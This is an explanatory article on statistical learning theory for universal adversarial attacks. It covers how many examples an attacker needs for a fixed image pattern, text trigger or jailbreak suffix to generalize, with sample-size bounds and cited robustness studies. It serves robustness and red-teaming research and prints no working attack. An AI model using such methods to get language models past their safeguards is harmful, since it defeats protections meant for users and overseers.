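# How much data universal attacks need, and what that means for robustness guarantees

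## Universal attacks, robust error and sample complexity

A universal attack on a machine-learning model is one fixed change that makes the model fail on many different inputs, including inputs the attacker never saw. It may be a faint pattern added to every photograph or a few words added to every question. It is a type of adversarial attack, which is a deliberate and usually small alteration of an input that causes a model to err. In the more familiar type, the attacker has to work out a new alteration for each input, but a universal attack only has to be worked out once, and anyone can use it afterwards.

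An attacker tries candidate attacks on a finite set of inputs and hopes the best one will work on others, while a defender trains a model on a finite set of inputs and hopes it will also resist attacks on new ones. How many examples each needs is a question for statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when a pattern found in a sample holds outside it.

### Tasks, attack classes and two examples

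A task is one input or request on which an attack can succeed or fail, such as an image, a question or an agent's assignment. The theory treats tasks as independent draws from a probability distribution, called the source. The attack class is the set of all attacks the attacker may choose from, such as every perturbation below a given size or every suffix of 20 tokens (the words or word fragments that language models process). A universal attack is a single member of this class that the attacker applies unchanged to every task, whereas the attacker computes a per-input attack separately for each task.

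The simplest example for images is a semi-transparent sticker on a camera lens, which adds the same pattern to every image the camera takes. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) cites a demonstration of this. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) gave the first formal definition, which requires a pattern below a set size that changes the model's label on at least a set share of images from the source. This definition counts changed labels, so an image that the model already had wrong could still count as fooled. The attack success rate is more often the share of tasks on which the model fails, so the two numbers can differ.

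The text example uses SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) put a single fixed word in front of the second sentence. This reduced one model's accuracy from 89.49% to 0.03% on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. They chose the word using one part of the data and measured its effect on another.

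A universal attack is slightly harder to define for text than for images of fixed size, because sentences vary in length. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes one solution: the attacker applies the same perturbation to every token, so the total change grows with the length of the sentence. The attacker can also avoid the problem by adding the same words to every sentence.

### The attack as a learned model

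Let F(a, x) be 1 if the model fails on task x under attack a, and 0 otherwise. The attacker can compute the average of F(a, x) over n training tasks, which is the attack's success rate on those tasks. But the attacker cares about the average over the whole source of tasks, which is the probability that the attack makes the model fail on a new task from that source. The attack generalization gap is the success rate on the training tasks minus the success rate on new tasks.

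In ordinary machine learning, the same gap separates a model's score on its training data from its score on new data. Here the attack takes the place of the learned model, the attack class corresponds to the set of models that a training procedure can output, and the search for a good attack corresponds to training. The target model stays fixed and is used only to score attacks. Wallace and colleagues, for example, search for the tokens that minimize an average loss over a data distribution, and approximate that average with batches of examples.

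Selection causes the gap. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 candidate attacks, each of which truly breaks 10% of tasks, and their successes are independent. The attacker tries them all on 10 tasks and keeps the best. There is about an 80% chance that at least one candidate breaks five or more of the 10, so the attacker sees a success rate of 50% or better from an attack that will break only 10% of new tasks. With 100 training tasks, the best candidate typically reaches only about 20%, because chance has less effect on success rates measured over more tasks.

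With enough data, the gap can nearly vanish. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 images to compute a pattern for the image network ResNet-152. The pattern changed the network's label for 85.4% of those images and for 84.0% of the 50,000 images in a separate validation set. The second figure is still an estimate, because a test set gives only a finite-sample approximation of the success rate, as Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) note in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*.

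### Sample complexity and the PAC standard

Sample complexity is the number of examples needed to reach a stated error with a stated probability. The definition includes a probability because any finite sample may be unrepresentative, and an error because a learner rarely learns the target exactly. Leslie Valiant's 1984 standard, "probably approximately correct" (PAC), requires the learner's error to be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample.

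Thresholds on a line show how this works. Each example is a number, and its correct label is "yes" if it lies at or above some unknown threshold and "no" otherwise. The learner guesses that the threshold sits at the smallest "yes" example. That guess can only be too high, and it errs only on numbers between the true threshold and itself. Now mark off a strip just above the true threshold that contains a share ε of the source. If even one example lands in the strip, the error is at most ε. All n examples miss it with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn), so it suffices that

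n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε.

Sixty examples are enough for an error of 5% with 95% confidence. Raising the confidence to 99.5% increases the number to 106, while cutting the error to 1% at 95% confidence increases it to 300. As is typical of such bounds, raising the confidence takes fewer extra examples than reducing the error.

There are infinitely many thresholds, so counting the candidates cannot explain why 60 examples suffice. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, instead measures the richness of a class of classifiers by the largest number of points the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds can label a single point "yes" or "no", but no threshold labels the lower of two points "yes" and the higher one "no", so their VC dimension is 1. Intervals, which label "yes" everything between two endpoints, have VC dimension 2, since no interval contains the outer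 two of three points without the middle one. A finite VC dimension makes a class PAC learnable for every source, and the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the dimension.

The idea carries over to attacks. Let the attacker do nothing except brighten an image, and let the model fail on each image once the brightening reaches that image's breaking point. The tasks are now points on a line and the attacks are thresholds. No amount of brightening breaks a sturdy image while sparing a fragile one, so the VC dimension of this attack class against this model is 1. (This attacker needs no data at all, since the strongest brightening is always the best choice. Real attack classes seldom have such an obvious winner.)

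In the threshold example some classifier was perfect, but usually no attack breaks every task. The attacker's PAC standard therefore requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen attack's true success rate be within ε of the best attack's in the class. A defender can similarly ask for a model that resists attack nearly as well as the best in its class, which may take more data than ordinary accuracy does. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) cites a result by Schmidt and colleagues in which, for one specific distribution, the amount of data needed is larger by a factor of order √d, where d is the number of input dimensions.

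### Two risks and the inequality between them

"Resists attack" can mean two things, and most of the confusion about universal attacks comes from running them together.

Universal risk = the maximum over attacks a of [ the average over inputs x of F(a, x) ]

Robust error = the average over inputs x of [ the maximum over attacks a of F(a, x) ]

Universal risk is the success rate of the best single attack. Robust error is the share of inputs that some allowed attack can cause the model to misclassify, where the attack can differ for each input. The robust generalization gap is robust error on new data minus robust error on the defender's training data. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) find that adversarial risk, the usual name for robust error and related measures, has no universally agreed definition. They also note that under the common definition, even a perfect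 classifier can have an adversarial risk above zero if an allowed change can move an input across the true boundary between two classes.

Universal risk never exceeds robust error, and the proof takes two lines:

1. For any attack a and input x, F(a, x) is at most the maximum of F(a′, x) over all attacks a′; averaging over x, the success rate of a is at most the robust error.
2. This holds for every a, so it holds for the best one.

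Mummadi and colleagues give the same result in words, noting that a per-input attacker can always use the same perturbation on every input. They add that universal risk is at least the model's ordinary error if doing nothing is an allowed attack.

The two can be far apart. In this table each of three attacks breaks exactly one of three inputs.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Best attack for this input |
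|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | fails | holds | holds | fails |
| Input B | holds | fails | holds | fails |
| Input C | holds | holds | fails | fails |
| Failure rate | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% |

Universal risk is 33% and robust error is 100%. With N inputs and N attacks in the same arrangement, universal risk drops to 1/N while robust error stays at 100%. This is the largest possible ratio between the two for N attacks, because an input counts towards robust error only if at least one attack succeeds on it, so robust error is at most N times universal risk. The bound is too loose to be useful for realistic attack classes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, for example, there are about 10⁹⁴ suffixes of 20 tokens. In the brightening example, by contrast, the two risks are equal because one attack is the worst for every image.

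Mummadi and colleagues split inputs into groups, let each group share one perturbation, and prove that the resulting risk never rises as the group size doubles from 1 to 2 to 4 and beyond. Groups of one give the robust error, and larger groups give a risk no lower than the universal risk. In the table, an attack shared by two different inputs succeeds half the time, so the successive risks are 100%, 50% and 33%.

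This ladder also describes the attack generalization gap, because an attack tuned to a group and scored on that same group is being scored on its training tasks. If the attacker always finds the best attack on the training tasks, expected training success starts at the robust error with one task and falls as tasks are added, towards the universal risk if the attack class is not too rich. The same attack's success on new tasks can never exceed the universal risk, so the universal risk lies between expected training success and success on new tasks.

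In *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, Xu and Singh (2024) restrict the attacker to perturbations that break at least k inputs. They show that the expected worst loss falls as k rises, and that it remains an upper bound on the universal loss as long as k is no greater than the number of inputs that the strongest universal perturbation breaks. They use this result to train image classifiers with k = 2. They argue that guarding against every per-input attack is overly conservative when the real attacker can use only universal ones, and their networks reach up to 10.3% higher accuracy on clean images than networks from standard certified training.

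A model can also improve on one risk and get worse on the other. Mummadi and colleagues trained two versions of a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, one against per-input perturbations and one against universal ones. They then looked for the smallest perturbation that made the network output a scene the attacker chose. With pixel values running from 0 to 255, per-input attacks needed a size of 11 against the first version and 5.9 against the second. Universal attacks needed 62.5 against the first and 111.7 against the second. These are the smallest successful attacks the search found, so smaller ones may exist, and the universal figures come from only 16 test images. Still, the reversal is large, and there is a sensible proposed explanation, which is that a per-input perturbation can erase edges in a particular picture, whereas a universal one can only add structure.

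Either risk is hard to measure because it involves a worst case. Samples are enough to estimate an average, but *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) observes that computing a worst case naively requires an exhaustive search, which may take exponentially more computation as the input's dimension grows. Testers run a search algorithm instead, and whatever it finds is a lower bound on the worst case over the inputs they tried.

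### Where the definition strains

**One attack per class.** Wallace and colleagues chose different words for different SNLI classes. Each word is a universal attack on its class if that class is treated as a separate source of tasks. The full set of words is not a universal attack on SNLI, because the attacker must know each pair's correct label before choosing a word. The set's overall success rate lies between universal risk and robust error. In the table above, it would be 100% if each input were its own class. An average across classes can also hide large differences between them. Words chosen against contradiction pairs lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average, depending on the model, compared with almost 90 for entailment pairs.

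**A program that writes a new attack for each task** should not count as a single universal attack, even though the program is fixed. If any function from tasks to alterations counted as one attack, the best function would pick the best alteration for each task. The maximum of the average would then become the average of the maximum, and universal risk would become robust error. Pydi and Jog study this kind of adversary, a map from inputs to altered inputs, and derive the conditions under which its risk matches other definitions. For continuous inputs, the match is not guaranteed.

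In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) used such a program as a first stage. A language model rewrote 1,618 maths questions one at a time, with up to 20 attempts each, and drew wrong answers from the model DeepSeek V3 on 574 of them, or 35%. This is a per-input success rate, and it is probably too high, because when the researchers checked by hand the rewritten questions that also worked against a second model, only 60% had kept their original meaning. By contrast, Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, describe a generator network that turns random noise into image perturbations without taking the image as input, so each pattern it produces is universal in the strict sense.

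AI safety researchers now use "universal" more loosely. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model past its safeguards, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes universal jailbreaks as "consistent attack strategies that work across many queries". A strategy that a person adapts to each query is closer to a program than to a fixed text. Learning theory still applies if someone can specify the set of possible programs, but that set is much larger than the set of short suffixes, and a guarantee for suffixes does not extend to it.

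Rajeev and colleagues extracted three fixed, irrelevant sentences and appended them to 225 maths problems. The stronger model, DeepSeek R1, gave wrong answers at a combined rate of 4.5%, against 1.5% from chance variation alone. Each sentence has the form of a universal attack because it stays the same on every problem. There is no mathematical answer to whether an attack that succeeds this rarely should be called universal. Park and colleagues say that there is no natural cutoff and that it depends on context. It therefore makes sense to report the failure rate under attack together with the failure rate without one.

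The combined figure also needs care because it counts a success whenever any of the three sentences works, which makes it a robust error over a class of three attacks. The best single sentence doubled the chance rate, so its success rate would be about 3%. The small inequality from the previous section is therefore visible even here, although 4.5% of 225 problems is only about ten, and using three sentences also gives a model's random errors more chances to appear.

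The cutoff can also matter outside mathematics. Willison (2026) reports that a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model prompted a response from the US government, and that Anthropic classed it as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

### New tasks, new kinds of task, new models

An attack's success rate depends on the tasks, their source and the model. Varying each one tests a different kind of generalization.

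The attack generalization gap measures generalization to new tasks from the same source. PAC bounds directly cover only this kind of generalization, because they assume that the training tasks and the new tasks are drawn from the same distribution.

When an attack is tested on new kinds of task, the source of the data changes. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) tests this kind of generalization. Its attack is a single input vector, trained on 30 problems from the hardest level of the maths benchmark MATH500 and then evaluated on other maths benchmarks, programming problems, and health and common-sense questions. A bound derived from the 30 maths problems does not apply to the programming problems without an assumption about how the two sources are related.

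Model transfer is success on a model that the attack was not trained on. The tasks may stay the same, but F changes because a different model is failing. Wallace and colleagues isolated this effect by training their SNLI words on two models, holding out a third, and running all three on the same test pairs. On entailment pairs, accuracy fell by an average of 88.7 points for one of the training models and 90.3 for the held-out model, so the attack was no weaker on the held-out model. In Rajeev and colleagues' experiment, the problems and the model changed together, so either change could explain a low success rate.

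How much transfer matters to an attacker depends on their access to the model. An attack is white-box if the attacker can use the model's parameters and black-box otherwise. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses slightly different definitions, in which a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, a black-box attacker has little or none, and gray-box attackers fall in between. A black-box attacker may still have query access, the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs.

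Access mainly affects the search for an attack. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate which small change does the most damage, while one who can only query the model must find it by trial and error. Both need the same number of tasks to guarantee a small gap for every attack in the class, because that guarantee holds however the attacker chose the attack. An attacker with neither parameters nor queries must train on a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target. More training tasks then bring the attacker closer to the best attack on the surrogate, but no number of tasks can show how well that attack works on the target.

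## How many tasks the theory says an attacker needs

If an attacker can score attacks on the real target, and the target never changes, the only uncertainty is which training tasks the attacker happened to draw. Learning theory bounds how much an unlucky draw can inflate the measured success rate, and this bound gives a number of tasks that is certainly enough.

### One attack, then the whole class

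Take a single attack that the attacker picked before looking at any tasks. Call its true success rate p and its success rate on n training tasks p̂. Each task is an independent draw on which the attack either works or does not, so p̂ behaves like the share of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that such a share exceeds its true value by g or more:

P(p̂ − p ≥ g) ≤ e^(−2ng²)

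If the attacker accepts a probability δ of a misleading sample, the right-hand side has to be at most δ, which requires

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2g²).

For a gap of 0.1 (ten percentage points) and δ = 0.05, an attacker needs 150 tasks just to test one attack.

An attacker who searches has a harder problem. They pick an attack because it did well on the training tasks, and the inequality does not apply to an attack chosen that way. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, deals with the same problem for prediction rules by asking for a sample that misleads about none of the candidates. Any one attack looks better than it is by g or more with probability at most e^(−2ng²). The probability that at least one attack in the class A does so is at most the sum of these probabilities, |A| · e^(−2ng²), where |A| is the number of attacks in the class. This step is the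 union bound. Setting the sum equal to δ gives

n = (ln|A| + ln(1/δ)) / (2g²).

With this many tasks, the guarantee covers every attack in the class at once, so it holds however the attacker searched.

There are 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible suffixes of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, so ln|A| is about 207. At δ = 0.05 and a gap of 0.1, the attacker needs about 10,500 tasks. This is only 70 times as many as a single candidate would require, because the number of tasks grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Each further token adds about 520 tasks. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% adds only about 200, but halving the gap quadruples the total to 42,000.

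The same sample nearly meets the PAC standard, which requires the chosen attack to come close to the best in the class. The best attack does not depend on the sample, so the single-attack inequality is enough to show that its success rate on the sample will not be far below its true rate. If the attacker picks the suffix that does best on 10,500 tasks, that suffix's true success rate is within about 11 points of the highest true rate in the class, again with 95% confidence.

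The bound is somewhat loose even in easy cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates that each break 10% of tasks, the best candidate's measured success rate after 100 tasks was typically about 10 percentage points too high, whereas the formula allows for 22. The gap is partly because the formula covers unlucky samples as well as typical ones. The rest comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which also has to hold for success rates near 50%, where measured rates vary most by chance.

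Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove a bound of the same form for prompts made of ordinary tokens. They count a success when a fixed prompt makes the model likely enough to give a specified answer, which is close to how an attacker might define success. The number of tasks required also grows in proportion to the prompt's length, but their proof uses Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random noise, and gives much larger constants. For 20 tokens, their bound requires about 176,000 tasks, 17 times as many as the plain union bound.

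### An attack that breaks every training task

Attackers often keep searching until an attack works on every training task. Success on every task is stronger evidence than a 60% success rate, because an attack with a true success rate of 90% would usually fail at least once in 50 attempts.

Call an attack weak if its true success rate is at most 1 − g. A weak attack breaks n independent tasks in a row with probability at most (1 − g)ⁿ, so the probability that any weak attack in the class does this is at most |A| · (1 − g)ⁿ. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives this argument for scientific hypotheses that agree with every observation so far, and *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009), a set of class notes, turns it into a sample size. Setting the expression equal to δ and solving for the gap gives

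gap ≤ 1 − e^(−(ln|A| + ln(1/δ)) / n).

When the gap is small, the right-hand side is close to (ln|A| + ln(1/δ)) / n. Halving the gap therefore takes twice as many tasks, rather than four times as many as under the first formula. For the 20-token suffix and a gap of 0.1, the attacker needs about 2,000 tasks instead of 10,500. For a single attack picked in advance, the attacker needs 29 tasks.

Most real attacks fall between these two cases. Suppose a suffix fails on 5% of the training tasks, and the attacker wants to be sure it fails on no more than 15% of new ones. A formula in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (2013) covers the whole range and gives about 6,300 training tasks as the number needed. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) discusses a tighter bound, the Chernoff Occam bound, which lowers that number to about 4,150.

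A better proof could not bring the 2,000 down much without some knowledge of how the attacks overlap. If every suffix breaks 90% of tasks and their successes are independent, a given suffix breaks 1,970 tasks in a row with probability of about 1 in 10⁹⁰. There are 10⁹⁰ suffixes, so more likely than not at least one of them breaks all 1,970 by luck.

Yu and colleagues prove a less artificial result about an actual transformer (the type of network behind current language models), although they designed it for the purpose. They take a source with many more possible tasks than the attacker's sample and assign a different prompt to every possible sample. They then construct a transformer on which each prompt works for the tasks in its own sample and for no others. In their theorem, prompts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 are enough for samples of 48 tasks. With probability at least 90%,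 some prompt's success rate on the training tasks differs from its rate on new ones by at least 90 percentage points. The zero-failure formula allows a gap of 99 points at 48 tasks, so it is hardly pessimistic for this model.

Yu and colleagues describe a sample proportional to prompt length as both necessary and sufficient for generalization. "Necessary" here means that no smaller sample is enough for every model and every source. An attacker facing a particular commercial model may need fewer tasks, because nobody built that model to memorize samples.

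### Replacing the count with a language-model prior

The formulas so far charge every suffix the same price. A line of plain English costs 207, and so does a string of random tokens. But the union bound only requires that the individual error probabilities add up to at most δ, and they can be unequal. Seldin describes δ as a confidence budget. The attacker gives each attack a a share π(a) of the budget, with the shares adding up to at most 1, and ln|A| becomes ln(1/π(a)):

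gap ≤ √[ (ln(1/π(a)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ]

This is the Occam bound. Equal shares of 1/|A| give back the earlier formula. The same substitution works in the zero-failure formula.

A language model provides natural shares, because it assigns a probability to every text. The term ln(1/π(a)) is then minus the text's log-likelihood, the logarithm of that probability. If a text has a log-likelihood of −17.4, the attacker needs as many tasks as if they had chosen from about 36 million equally likely attacks, however many texts were possible in principle. If the text's length can also vary, the shares have to cover all lengths together. A language model can do this by assigning a probability to stopping after each token.

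The attacker must fix the shares before looking at the training tasks. Otherwise they could give the whole budget to whichever attack did best, and the penalty would only seem to disappear. This is why π is called a prior.

PAC-Bayes theory generalizes the Occam bound to an attacker who picks at random from several attacks. The penalty is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the attacker's final distribution is from the prior. Spreading the choice evenly over 100 equally likely texts lowers the penalty by ln 100, or 4.6, but the guarantee then applies to their average success. For a single text, the divergence is minus its log-likelihood, and the usual PAC-Bayes bound is slightly worse than the Occam bound. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* gives the difference as an extra term of ln(2√n)/n, which is negligible for thousands of tasks but noticeable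 for 25.

The table gives the number of tasks needed for a gap of 0.1 with 95% confidence.

| What the attacker chooses | Cost | Tasks, any training result | Tasks, if it broke every training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack picked in advance | 0 | 150 | 29 |
| Best of 1,000 candidates listed in advance | 6.9 | 496 | 94 |
| A text with log-likelihood −17.4 | 17.4 | 1,021 | 194 |
| 20 tokens from a list of 185 | 104 | 5,400 | 1,020 |
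| 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 | 207 | 10,500 | 2,000 |

A language-model prior helps only if the attack resembles text to which the model assigns high probability. Averaged over all 20-token strings, the negative log-probability is at least 207 under any prior, so a model that favours English must give most gibberish a lower probability than a uniform prior would. The attacker can limit this disadvantage by giving half the prior probability to the language model's distribution and spreading the other half equally over all strings. The negative log-probability is then at most 208 for any suffix and stays low for predictable ones.

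The term for choosing a suffix can also be read as storage. Dividing it by ln 2 converts it into bits, and a 20-token suffix takes about 299 of them. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) uses the same kind of bound to certify models that check other models' outputs for safety. In one configuration, the adjustment to a checker with 8 billion parameters fits in 80 bits. In the theory's terms, this is a much smaller choice than a 20-token suffix, because what matters is how many alternatives the data had to decide between, not the size of the model.

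### What two studies of ordinary prompts found

The two main studies of this prior looked at ordinary prompts, the instructions that people write to get better answers, and not at attacks. The same theorem applies to attacks because it needs only a score between 0 and 1 on each of n independent tasks. For a prompt, the score records whether the answer is right, and for an attack, whether the model fails.

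In *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) worked with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with one short text per class and picks the closest. The researchers built these texts one token at a time, choosing each time the token that gave the fewest errors on the training images. They used the language model LLaMA-7B as the prior and calculated the bounds at 99% confidence. The ImageNet row below uses prompts written by people, and all the other rows use prompts from this search.

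| Dataset | Training error | Test error | Bound, equal shares | Bound, language-model prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes of small photographs) | 2.3% | 2.8% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 14.2% | 18.0% | 47.1% | 26.6% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 7.0% | 11.5% | 60.1% | 26.0% |
| fMoW (satellite images) | 51.4% | 54.7% | 72.3% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 24.3% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 31.9% |
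| CIFAR-10, 20 images per class | 2.0% | 13.8% | 167.5% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 images per class | 15.6% | 36.7% | 180.1% | 63.7% |

These bounds are very tight for neural networks. On ImageNet, the language-model prior gives a bound about 6 percentage points above the test error, whereas earlier bounds that did not tune the prior on data were above 90%. The published CIFAR-10 figures imply that the prior reduces the penalty for the ten class texts from about 1,100 to about 140. With only 20 images per class, equal shares give an uninformative bound above 100%, while the language-model prior gives one below 64%.

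Two further experiments suggest that the search was effectively choosing from fewer prompts than the total number possible. When the researchers gave some of the training images random labels, training and test accuracy fell together, so the search could not find prompts that memorized the noise. When they limited the search to a random 1% of the vocabulary on CIFAR-100, the error rose by less than two points. They also used the language model to shorten the list of allowed tokens, in the strictest case from 32,000 to 185. That reduction roughly halves the sample size the theory requires for a 20-token text, as the table of sample sizes shows.

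Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, studied the case of a few hundred examples. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to label online comments as hate speech or not. An automatic procedure rewrote the prompts, and in most runs it minimized the bound instead of the training error. They also changed the prior by first giving the language model a short description of the topic, which makes prompts on that topic more likely. The last column gives their bound at 90% confidence, recalculated as though they had scored every prompt on 160 comments.

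| Prompt | What the prior starts from | Log-likelihood | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | Nothing | −39.6 | 20.0% | 14.5% | 81.8% |
| Hand-written | Topic description | −26.9 | 17.5% | 14.5% | 64.4% |
| Searched for low training error | Topic description | −83.3 | 8.7% | 14.1% | 95.3% |
| Searched for a low bound | Nothing | −44.5 | 13.3% | 14.9% | 73.4% |
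| Searched for a low bound | Topic description | −17.4 | 13.1% | 11.2% | 46.8% |
| Searched for a low bound | Text fitted to earlier successful prompts | −28.9 | 13.3% | 10.4% | 58.7% |

Adding the topic description reduced the negative log-probability of the unchanged hand-written prompt by 12.6. The prompt with the lowest training error was also the longest and least likely, and it did worse on new comments than on its training comments. The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weak because the confidence intervals of all six test errors overlap. The researchers fitted the prior in the last row to prompts from an earlier search, so that row's bound is strictly valid only if the earlier search used different comments.

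Now apply the numbers to an attack. Suppose an attack text has a log-likelihood of −17.4, like the four-word prompt in the fifth row, and it works on all 25 training tasks. With 95% confidence, its success rate on new tasks is at least

e^(−(17.4 + 3.0) / 25) ≈ 44%.

The slightly looser PAC-Bayes version gives 40%. The guarantee drops to 18% if the log-likelihood is −39.6, as it is for the hand-written prompt without a topic description. If the attacker weights all 20-token suffixes equally, the same 25 successes guarantee only 0.02%. Counting only five-token texts raises this to 11%. So 25 tasks can support a useful guarantee, but only for a text that the attacker's prior already made fairly likely.

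Neither study measured whether real attack texts are that likely. In a long jailbreak written in fluent prose, each token would probably be fairly likely given the ones before it, but the whole text would still be very unlikely. If every token is treated as equally likely, a 1,000-token text has a negative log-probability of about 10,400, which would require more than half a million tasks for a gap of 0.1.

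Akinwande and colleagues note that their bounds hold only if CLIP's developers did not train it on the images used to choose the prompts, which they could not check because the training data are not public. A similar assumption matters for attacks. If a developer has trained a model to refuse the requests in a public benchmark, those requests are no longer typical of new ones, and success on them may understate success elsewhere. The prior can also depend on the benchmark. If the language model that supplies it was trained on published attacks developed on the same benchmark, it will rate those attacks as likely partly because they worked there, and the bound will look better than it should.

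### Continuous perturbations

A pattern added to an image can in theory take infinitely many values, so ln|A| is infinite. On a computer the class is finite, but the bound is still large. Take an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, and let the pattern shift each value by a whole number from −10 to 10. Then ln|A| is 150,528 · ln 21, or about 458,000, and the union bound puts the number of images needed at 23 million. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 images to compute their pattern against ResNet-152, and its success rate was only 1.4 points lower on new images.

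Nearly identical patterns have nearly identical effects, so counting them separately is redundant. Covering numbers avoid some of this redundancy. The attacker picks a finite grid of patterns such that every allowed pattern lies within a distance r of one on the grid, applies the union bound to the grid alone, and adds an allowance for the distance. This requires a score that changes gradually. An attack's success jumps from 0 to 1, so the attacker replaces it with a smoother score, such as how strongly the model prefers the wrong label. If moving a pattern by r changes this score by at most s on any image, the training average and the true average each change by at most s, so the allowance is 2s.

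If there are d adjustable values, each between −c and c, the grid needs about (c/r)^d patterns, and the natural logarithm of that number is d · ln(c/r). With c/r = 10, this logarithm is still about 347,000 for the image example. It depends far more on the number of adjustable values than on the fineness of the grid. For a pattern built from 100 fixed shapes of adjustable strength, it would be about 230, close to the value for a 20-token suffix, although the best pattern of this kind may also be a weaker attack.

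The VC dimension is based on counting behaviours rather than measuring distance. Each attack sorts the tasks into those it breaks and those it does not. Only finitely many sortings of n tasks are possible, and two attacks with the same sorting are indistinguishable in training. Seldin explains that this makes an infinite class manageable because the data can only select a sorting, so choosing between attacks with the same sorting cannot be a way of fitting the data. If the class has VC dimension D and n is at least D, there are at most (en/D)^D sortings, where e is about 2.718. The logarithm of this number replaces ln|A|, with somewhat larger constants because the proof compares the training tasks with a second, imaginary sample.

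A much sharper result holds for the brightening attack, which had VC dimension 1. Its success rate is the share of images whose breaking point lies below the chosen brightness, so it is a cumulative distribution. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, 150 images are enough to keep the gap below 0.1 for every level of brightness at once, so choosing among infinitely many attacks takes no more images here than testing one.

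The VC dimension is much harder to use for a large network. It depends on the target as well as the attack class, and the known general bounds grow with both the number of adjustable values and the number of arithmetic steps the network performs. There are billions of these steps, so the resulting sample sizes are too large to be useful. Finite text classes are easier because a class of |A| attacks has a VC dimension of at most log₂|A|. For the 20-token suffix, the VC dimension is at most 299.

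### Why an attacker may need far fewer

These sample sizes are sufficient but not necessary for a particular attacker. They ensure that the measured success rate is accurate for every attack in the class, most of which the attacker would never consider. The attacker needs only one attack that works, even if the measured success rates of all the others are inaccurate.

*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* reports that an ordinary linear classifier, trained on CLIP's image features with 20 images per class, did much better than its bound. The bound was 259%, but the test error was 3.8%, lower than the 13.8% of the prompts with the 63% bound. Universal attacks show the same kind of difference. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) reports about 80% success on 50,000 validation images after training on 1,000.

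One reason is that good attacks may be common. Suppose that one suffix in a million breaks every training task, and that the attacker picks at random among those. On average, at most a share (1 − g)ⁿ of the class is weak and still breaks all n tasks. Once that share is far below one in a million, the attacker's pick is almost certainly not weak. For a gap of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this takes about 200 tasks, compared with 2,000 from the count, because the number of tasks now depends on the logarithm of one million instead of ln|A|.

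Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, discuss this version of the bound for neural networks and give experimental evidence that the size of the class can be the wrong thing to count. They trained networks on yes-or-no functions of seven binary inputs and enlarged the class by allowing increasingly complex functions. A learner that chose at random among the functions fitting the data made more errors as the class grew, roughly as the union bound predicts. A standard network's error barely changed, because its training strongly favoured simple functions anyway. An attack search may or may not have a similarly helpful bias, and we can't tell from the theory without examining the search itself.

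If the attacker listed the candidates before seeing the training tasks, as in the row for 1,000 candidates above, only those candidates need to be counted. A search that follows the model's gradients chooses candidates based on the training tasks and would have chosen others with different tasks, so the count has to include every candidate it might have proposed.

Holding tasks back is a more reliable way to save data. The attacker searches on one set of tasks by any method, keeps a few finalists, and scores them on tasks not used in the search. As Seldin notes, this validation is itself a choice from a small class, so the number of finalists matters but the search method doesn't. Testing one finalist takes 150 fresh tasks for a gap of 0.1, even if it is the 1,000-token jailbreak that would have needed half a million training tasks. Testing ten and keeping the best takes 265, or 51 if the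 winner breaks every one of them. Lamb and colleagues make the same accounting explicit, since recording which of K options someone chose takes about log₂ K bits.

The attacker can use the held-out tasks only once, because revising the attack in response to the scores and testing it again on the same tasks turns them into training data. Screening also only recognizes a good attack that the search has already found. If the first set of tasks was too small for the search to find one, the held-out results will only show that it failed.

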